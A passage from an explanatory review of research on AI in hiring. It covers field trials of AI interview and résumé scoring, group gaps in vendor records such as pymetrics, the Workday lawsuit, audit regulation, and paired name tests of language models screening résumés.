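Whether the tool was unfair to men depends on whether the women in this pool were stronger candidates, which is hard to establish. Women scored 0.19 points higher than men on the tool's five-point scale, and 0.10 points higher after adjustment for applicants' other characteristics. The adjustment hardly changed the advantage for minority applicants, which went from 0.14 points to 0.12.

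The comparison also does not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of having less information. The recruiters heard every applicant's voice and often saw a face, which the tool did not have access to. Recruiters who read only the transcripts might also have scored women higher, in which case an employer could get some of the benefit without AI.

### Which scores predicted later careers

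About a year after the applications, Avery and colleagues searched LinkedIn for the applicants and found around 80% of them. They recorded whether each person had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and whether the person's latest job title was senior.

People whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers analysed both scores together, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9, so the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the AI scores. Among people who had been unemployed, those with a higher AI score were 7.9 points more likely to find work, compared with 1.2 points for the recruiters' score. The recruiters' scores did not predict seniority. Avery and colleagues describe the AI scores as generally at least twice as predictive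 as the recruiters' scores.

The tool's lead is less certain than that summary suggests. For new jobs, and for finding work after unemployment, the difference between the AI score and the recruiters' score is significant only at the 10% level. The difference for seniority is clearer, but a senior title may partly reflect a rank the person already held, and the link weakens after adjustment for experience and education. Neither score predicted much. The AI score explained about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%. An ordinary program that compared résumés with the job description came fairly close to the interview tool on this outcome, at 5.4 points.

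LinkedIn is also an imperfect measure because it records other employers' choices, including their biases. If those employers tend to prefer men, a tool that scores women higher would look worse than it should, so such a preference can't explain why the tool did better. A more serious concern is that the test may be partly circular. Many large companies use the same platform, and some applicants may have found their new jobs by giving answers that the same tool, or a similar one, scored highly.

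### Errors in the recruiters' scores

Avery and colleagues looked for reasons why experienced recruiters predicted so little, and found three patterns.

One bias was anchoring, in which a first impression pulls later judgments towards it. Recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each of the other four. Some correlation is expected, since a good speaker tends to give several good answers, but the tool's scores for the same answers correlated at only 0.49 to 0.56. Each further answer also improved the tool's prediction of who would find a new job, while the recruiters' predictions were about as good after one answer as after five.

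The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day. Each recruiter scored roughly 250 interviews over 15 days, in random order, so morning and evening applicants should have been equally good on average. Scores were low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. Scores from late in the day were also worse at predicting who would later find a job.

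Finally, the recruiters' ratings clustered together. Nearly half fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and so many applicants tied near the top that the recruiters' top tenth and top quarter were almost the same list. Recruiters who used more of the scale seemed to predict better, but with only four recruiters, the evidence is weak.

None of these errors concerns gender or race. The order of interviews was random, so harsher scoring in the late morning affects men and women alike. The errors help explain why the recruiters' scores predicted careers poorly, but not why the scores were lower for women and minority applicants. A model can average out this kind of noise.

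### Applicants who leave before the scoring

These scores cover only people who finished a recorded interview, and most of those invited to one did not. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview in which a person asked the same questions, or a control group that only had to click a link to confirm interest. In the control group, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those assigned to live interviews and 40% of those assigned to recorded ones.

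Strong applicants also dropped out. Among the most experienced 10%, 36% of those invited to a recorded interview continued, compared with 89% of the control group. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview, although men and women in the control group were about equally likely to continue. As a result, the pool of people who finished was about 5 percentage points more male, though this shift fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. There was no similar pattern by race.

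Having to record an interview seems to have put people off more than being assessed by AI did. Participation differed by only 3 points between invitations that said AI would assess the interview and those that said the hiring team would, and this difference could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered participation by 6 points. In a separate survey experiment, 606 people with suitable skills imagined receiving one of the invitations. Those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, and rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8).

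Replacing live interviews with recorded ones scored by this tool therefore affects an employer's shortlist in two opposite ways. Fewer women reach the scoring, but those who remain get higher scores. The second effect was larger in this experiment, about 15 points in the top quarter compared with 5 points in the pool. An employer that adopts recorded interviews but still has recruiters score them gets only the first effect. An auditor who calculates impact ratios from the scored interviews would miss that effect, because the women who left have no scores.

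An earlier experiment had suggested that women prefer to have AI assess them. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) invited 726 applicants for a web-developer job to type answers to five questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI software would evaluate the answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would. Among applicants who expected a hiring team, 52% of women and 60% of men finished. Among those who expected AI, the share was about 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. In a survey of 129 American technology workers, women were more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain the women's behaviour.

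The larger 2024 recruitment drive did not reproduce this result, because announcing AI evaluation had nearly the same small effect on men and women. The web-developer experiment took place more than two years earlier, asked for typed answers instead of recordings, and included only about 175 women. Its result may hold for typed interviews, but it is weak evidence that AI evaluation generally attracts women.

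### Hidden names and visible scores

The web-developer study also tested whether human evaluators' ratings depended on a group cue, the applicant's first name. Avery and colleagues paid 507 people who worked in technology, most of whom had been involved in hiring, to rate four applicants each from 0 to 100. Every evaluator saw interview answers and a short profile for two men and two women. Some evaluators saw the profiles with first names, some without names, and some with both names and a score from the AI tool.

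Evaluators who saw applicants' names but not the AI score gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. Without names there was no gap, so the difference came from knowing the applicant's gender rather than from the quality of the answers. When evaluators saw both the name and the AI score, the gap was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The tool itself scored men and women about equally, at 30 and 32.

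Avery and colleagues conclude that showing evaluators the AI scores closed the gap between women's and men's ratings. For average ratings this is not quite established, because the change in the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The evidence is stronger at the top of the ratings, where shortlists come from (p = 0.02), and among evaluators who believed that men are better web developers. Those evaluators rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the AI score and 0.6 points lower with it.

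The researchers combined the two halves of the study and estimate that AI would raise women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile of ratings by 7.7 points, more than doubling it. Part of that estimate comes from the rise in women's completion rates, which did not appear in the later experiment. Hiding the names also removed the gap between men and women, and it requires no AI.

### Résumé screening

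Résumé screening affects more people than interviewing does, because most applicants are never interviewed. Cowgill tested the theory of noisy recruiters at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these 800 to go straight to an interview, and the other half went through the recruiters as usual. Neither the recruiters nor the interviewers knew about the algorithm.

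Candidates whom the algorithm selected but the recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less famous colleges, and people without referrals or work experience.

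In this trial, the algorithm could only add interviews. Everyone it scored below 10% still went to a recruiter, who could select them. The trial therefore shows that recruiters had been overlooking good applicants, many from unusual backgrounds, but not whom the company would lose if the algorithm could also reject people, as many employers let such software do.

Cowgill also compared the algorithm's internal weights with its effects on different kinds of applicant, and the two often had opposite signs. An algorithm can put a negative weight on inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if the recruiters it replaces penalised inexperience more. Someone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that the algorithm harmed these applicants.

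Two algorithms with similar accuracy can also have opposite effects on minority applicants. Li and colleagues studied past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms that estimate the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview, and that update their estimates as results come in. One is a standard algorithm. The other is their own exploring algorithm, which also raises an applicant's score when the estimate is more uncertain.

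Suppose the estimate for an applicant with a familiar background is 30%, give or take 2 points, and the estimate for one with an unfamiliar background is 27%, give or take 10. The standard algorithm selects the first applicant for an interview. The exploring algorithm compares the top of each range, 32% and 37%, and selects the second. The result of that interview makes the next estimate for a similar applicant more certain, so applicants with that background keep their advantage only if they do well.

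| | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did. An employer that compared the algorithms only by the share of interviewees hired would choose the standard one, and would cut the share of its interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half. The exploring algorithm selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did even when it received no data on race, ethnicity or gender.

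The figures for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms would have chosen (the "selective labels" problem). Li and colleagues filled the gap with the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. This works only if screeners could not see signs of quality that are missing from the data. To check, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If screeners could see such signs, the applicants that strict screeners let through should have done better than those that lenient screeners let through, but they did not.

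*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used random assignment in a similar way in the courts, relying on differences between judges to evaluate an algorithm for bail decisions. Cowgill describes the results on reducing demographic bias as promising.

Both résumé studies judge candidates partly by whether the employer made them an offer, so any bias among interviewers affects both the algorithm and the standard used to grade it. Cowgill's productivity data are a partial safeguard, as are the performance ratings and promotions that Li and colleagues had for a small number of hires. Those ratings and promotions were more closely related to the scores from Li and colleagues' algorithms than to the scores from a model that imitated the recruiters.

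### AI interviewers

Some newer tools use a large language model to interview applicants, adapting the questions to their answers. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested one made by the recruitment company micro1. The study randomly assigned 36,862 applicants for a junior developer job to an AI interview or to résumé screening. Recruiters then chose 35 people from each route for a final interview with someone who did not know which route each person had taken. The pass rate was 54% for the AI route and 34% for the résumé route.

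Although the experiment was large, this result depends on 70 people. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 23 points, so the true difference could be zero. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points, which was just statistically significant. A follow-up with more people found a difference in the same direction. Five months later, about 23% of applicants who had passed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with about 18% of those with the highest résumé score.

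The trial does not compare AI with unaided recruiters, because a keyword program scored the résumés in the other route and recruiters made the final choice in both. It also provides little evidence about gender or race among the people selected. Only about a quarter of those invited to the AI interview completed it, and women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out.

The clearest group difference was in age and experience. Aka and colleagues ranked applicants by their AI interview score and by their résumé score. The third of applicants who gained most from the AI ranking averaged 24 years of age and 2.7 years of experience, while the third who lost most averaged 27 and 5.6. They see this as a new opportunity for people early in their careers. It could equally be the beginning of an outcome gap for older applicants, but a pool with an average age of 25 is poorly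 suited to detecting one.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that isolates the effect of the interviewer better than the micro1 trial does. According to Avery and colleagues, it compares applicants who spoke to an AI agent with applicants who spoke to a human, and tracks how they did later in recruitment. In the micro1 trial, the comparison group had no first interview, so some of the benefit may come from holding an interview and not from having AI conduct it.

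### Which jobs and employers took part

The trials by Avery, Cowgill and Aka and their colleagues were all of hiring for technology jobs, and Li and colleagues' data come from well-paid professional work. Men are a majority of applicants for many of these jobs, so a tool that scores women higher makes the workforce more balanced. The same tool could make the workforce less balanced where most applicants are women. Women were 71% of applicants for the content-creator job, compared with 21% for the programmer job.

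Employers that let researchers study their hiring may also be unusual. Cowgill cites two economists who asked what manager would allow an academic to experiment with a firm's hiring. A company that agrees probably expects its software to do well, and one that has seen poor results has little reason to invite a study. In the micro1 trial, two of the four authors were affiliated with the company whose product they tested.

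The tools differ as much as the employers do. The interview tool that gave women higher scores learned from panels of trained raters and scored only transcripts. A tool that learned from one company's past hires, or that also scored voices and faces, could give quite different results for the same applicants.

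## What the records of deployed hiring systems show

Records of hiring systems in everyday use cover many more decisions than trials comparing AI with recruiters, but vendors and employers rarely release the records. Most of the public evidence comes from one vendor that gave its data to researchers, a lawsuit against the software company Workday, and a New York City law that requires audits.

### A gap that pooling hides

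The largest set of records comes from pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor's own researchers had earlier pooled all its applications and found no group difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues found the same for race in the pooled data, but their result changed when they tested each position separately.

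| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

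The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, but about one in ten of the positions tested had an adverse impact on them. Those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, and nearly 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

An invented example with two jobs shows how this can happen. The same vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

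| | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 50 of 100 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 200 (65%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | 1.04 |

The finance job shows adverse impact (z is about 2.3). In the pooled figures, however, Black applicants seem to do slightly better than White applicants, because most Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. Even if each group had sent 100 applications to each job, the pooled ratio would be 0.85 and the vendor would pass.

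Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Cancelling was probably a minor factor at pymetrics, since only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted a smaller number with large ones. Averaging within one type of work also hid the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

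Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. The procedure ranks m tests from the smallest p-value to the largest and accepts the first k, where k is the highest rank whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / m. Without this correction, they would have found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 positions instead of 82. A regulator deciding where to look first might still reasonably start with the longer list.

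Bommasani and colleagues also estimated that, in the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed if both groups had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group. The gaps between men and women were much smaller. Only 17 positions had an adverse impact on women, and one on men.

The main weakness in these figures is missing data. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race, so they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. As a result, they expect their totals to be too low. The ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

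### How the gaps arose without data on race

The pymetrics models receive no names, addresses or schools, and the company tries to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they cannot say why its efforts to remove bias did not work for every position, though the design allows for several explanations.

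Game results can act as proxies for group membership. If groups differ on average in how they play, a model that rewards one style of play will recommend their members at different rates. If the 50 employees a bank picks as examples play unusually cautiously, the model will favour caution, whether or not caution helps in the job.

A check before deployment also covers only the people in the test sample. Suppose a model recommends 60% of White people and 50% of Black people in that sample, a ratio of 0.83. If later applicants differ slightly from the sample and the rate for Black applicants falls to 46%, the ratio drops to 0.77 and the model fails the check. The records contain about three times as many positions as models, so many models screened applicants for several positions, each with its own applicant pool.

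Nobody has established whether the gaps reflect differences in suitability. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance and did not test whether the games predict it. If the games predict it well, an employer might be able to defend a position's low impact ratio as job-related. Otherwise, thousands of people lost a chance at a job because of a test that doesn't predict how well they would do it.

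### What human screeners would have done

The study shows that the software produced outcome gaps, but not whether they were larger or smaller than those the employers' own staff would have produced, because no recruiter judged the same applicants. It therefore does not support the Stanford HAI summary's statement that the tools "increase racial bias".

The closest comparison, though a loose one, is with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to large US employers. The average impact ratio for Black names was about 0.92, close to the pooled 0.90 at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues also note that about 7% of the jobs in the experiment discriminated against Black names, compared with their own figure of 10.6% of positions. But the experiment measured the effect of the name itself, while the pymetrics gap is between real applicants, who may differ in many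 ways. The employers in the experiment may also have used screening software.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. pymetrics had supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that did not let it block publication. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from volunteering data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

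### One vendor, many employers

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. A recruiter's mistake usually keeps an applicant from one job, but if many employers use the same model, the applicant faces the same mistake at each of them. In the worst case, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection, a person is turned down for every position they apply for.

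The pymetrics records contain 42 models that more than one company used. An applicant to two companies that share a model gets the same evaluation from both. Few people in the data were in this position, but a weaker version of the problem was common. Because pymetrics reuses each person's game results for 330 days, different models score the same performance, and they may give weight to similar aspects of it.

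To measure the effect, the researchers compared the rate of systemic rejection with the rate that separate, unrelated decisions would produce. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all k positions reject someone is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The average position rejects about 42% of applications. At that rate, two independent positions would both reject about 18% of the people who applied to them, while two that share a model would both reject the same 42%. Four independent positions would all reject about 3%, but in the records, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were rejected by all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten, compared with about 0.02% expected if the positions were independent and rejected at the average rate. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so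 the 4% is about 21 people, while over 35,000 applied to four. The formal test, which uses each position's own selection rate, decisively rules out independence.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same test on the data from Kline and colleagues, treating résumés with the same name and other key characteristics as one applicant. Systemic rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. For example, 58.2% of applicants with two applications heard from neither employer, compared with an expected 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be specific to having one vendor screen everyone.

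This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants vary. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any position and the other half have a 64% chance, and that every employer decides separately. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but (0.2⁴ + 0.64⁴) / 2, or about 8.5%, of applicants are rejected by all four positions. That is close to the 10% at pymetrics, even though the employers in this example share no software. Some of the excess could therefore come from employers recognising the same weak applicants. The study acknowledges that it cannot determine whether the people with repeated rejections would have done the jobs well.

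A simulation gives some idea of how much the rejections depend on where people apply. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and got results for 939 people. Even the least successful person passed 52 models. In practice people can't apply everywhere, so the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. With that limit, people would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Passing a model only gets an application to a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

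### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley describes something close to systemic rejection in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that use its recruiting tools. According to HR Dive, the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, and Mobley inferred that they were automated. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) adds, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have served as a proxy for race. These are allegations, and the number of rejections alone doesn't establish their cause, because employers that decide separately can also reject the same person 100 times.

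The rulings so far concern who may sue Workday and under which laws. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed claims of disparate impact. She also let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this approval a "low bar". Lin did not decide in that order whether the software has a disparate impact on older applicants.

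In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. No court has ruled on whether Workday's software is biased.

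The plaintiffs have had trouble getting data that would help settle the question. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, which belong to the customers under Workday's contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but outsiders cannot check this while the results stay privileged. The pymetrics study was possible because its researchers had records that these plaintiffs lack, showing each recommendation and the race of many applicants.

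In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that employers make the decisions, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data don't include ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

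One of Workday's arguments rests on a rough comparison of the employers named in the plaintiffs' statements, of which 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. The company says applicants report the same rejections and silence from both groups. If accurate, this makes a rejection weaker evidence that the software was responsible. It would not rule out bias, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and a moderate difference between age groups would not show up in such statements. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

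Few similar cases exist. Experts quoted by Claims Journal suggest that many applicants never learn that an employer used AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated. Connecticut has given companies a small incentive to reveal their bias tests. Under a state law in effect since October 2026, using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim, but the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

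### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. In principle, these audits should be a second large source of records, but they have revealed little, partly because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them. When an employer posts no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues calls this "null compliance".

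The city has done little to find out. Mills reports that in a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had misrouted complaints and checked the posted audits only superficially. It has promised to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so stricter enforcement could become expensive for employers.

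Even with full compliance, audits that pool data could miss adverse impact. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor historical data from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating impact ratios. An audit of pymetrics that merged the data this way would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed all 82 positions with adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position instead, but small employers may not have enough applicants per position.

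### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk" by default. The category also includes systems that monitor and evaluate people at work, such as software that grades call-centre staff. Companies that supply these systems and employers that use them both have duties under the Act. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, the date that Bommasani and colleagues and Lichtenberg give. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer hold.

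## Paired tests of language models that screen résumés

Paired tests, unlike the records of deployed systems, can isolate the effect of a name, and researchers can run thousands of them on a language model at little cost. The results conflict. Models favour men or White applicants in some tests and women or Black applicants in others, while two of the most recent tests show no clear overall effect of names.

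### A reversal after 2023

Gao and colleagues ran one of the largest of these tests, on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, matched to the large employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name, which was distinctively White in one and distinctively Black in the other. In each request, the researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager, gave it the advertisement and one profile, and asked whether to call the applicant. The model could answer only "yes" or "no". They set the models to give their most likely answer every time, and switched off reasoning in those that normally reason before answering.

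The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes to résumés with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to résumés with Black names. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. The gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and those gaps remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Two others favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but those gaps are significant only before the correction. The remaining four had no significant gap.

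The results for gender were similar. In 48,048 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models tested, two had no significant gap and ten favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

The net gaps understate how many decisions changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest race gap, gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its net gap of 3.01 points means about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the White one. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same request differently even at this setting, but noise should favour each name equally often, so it cannot easily explain the net gap.

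Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. In their account, early models reproduced a preference for White names from their training text, developers then overcorrected, and the newest models are moving towards neutrality. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and offer a similar explanation.

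Neither team tested this explanation, which would require comparing the same models before and after post-training. Bone and colleagues made that comparison and found that the results for race and gender changed little in most models, which offers limited support at most. Gao and colleagues' account also relies on a single product for its "before" case. Release date cannot fully explain the results either, because Llama-3.3-70B came out only a few months after Llama-3.1-8B and had no significant race gap.

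### Studies that point elsewhere

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tested GPT-3.5, possibly in a different version, and got the opposite result for gender. They asked it to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned names, experience, education and skills at random instead of using identical pairs. Résumés with women's names scored 0.45 points higher on average than those with men's names.

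The results for race depended on gender. Compared with White men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower and Black women 0.38 points higher. These differences largely cancel out, so the average gap between Black and White applicants was only 0.07 points. An audit that compared applicants by race alone could have missed the penalty on Black men. Small differences in score can still affect decisions. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely.

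The researchers later extended the test to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher and most scored Black men lower. The penalty on Black men therefore did not disappear with the models of 2024.

The often-cited figure that language models prefer White names 85% of the time comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). The study tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers compared 554 résumés, under different names, with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. For each model and occupation, they tested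 whether the groups were selected at equal rates. White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1% of tests, and Black names in 8.6%. Black men were never favored over White men.

The 85.1% is the share of tests with a significant difference and does not measure the size of those differences. It also depends on which names the researchers used. In the main test, they chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Real applicants' names also differ in how common they are, so the first result could matter in practice, but it cannot be attributed to race alone.

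Language models favoured men in a more recent test. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt gave it the role of an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert.

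But the two versions differed in descriptive words as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". A follow-up tested four models on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one for the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

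### How the task, the cue and the advertisement change the result

Some of these conflicting results may be compatible, because the studies asked different questions. A model could favour women when deciding whom to interview and men when estimating pay. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that Nghiem and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, with the same groups doing better in a hiring choice and worse in a salary estimate. The conflict over GPT-3.5 and gender is harder to explain. One study asked for a yes or no and the other for a score, and they also used different résumés and names, so the published results don't show which difference mattered.

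The cue used to signal race can also change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and plain statements often produced a difference, but not always in the same direction.

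The researchers then compared how each cue changed a model's answers across requests. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same. Changes for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 when the kind of cue differed. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. The requests were for advice, not hiring decisions, but the results give reason to doubt that a test using names shows how a model treats a group in general.

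Including a name on a résumé can change the score a model gives it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with the same résumé without a name. It reports that some models scored the named versions lower, whatever gender or race the name suggested, while others scored them higher. A test that compares only two names misses any effect they share. If it finds a gap, it doesn't show whether the model marked one name down or the other up.

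The job advertisement is another source of variation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited candidates who differed only in stated race or gender. One experiment used two advertisements for each job. One had inclusive wording, such as a welcome to under-represented candidates, and the other stressed cultural fit and polish.

| | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
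|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic candidates | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian candidates | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| White candidates | 7.16 | 6.16 |

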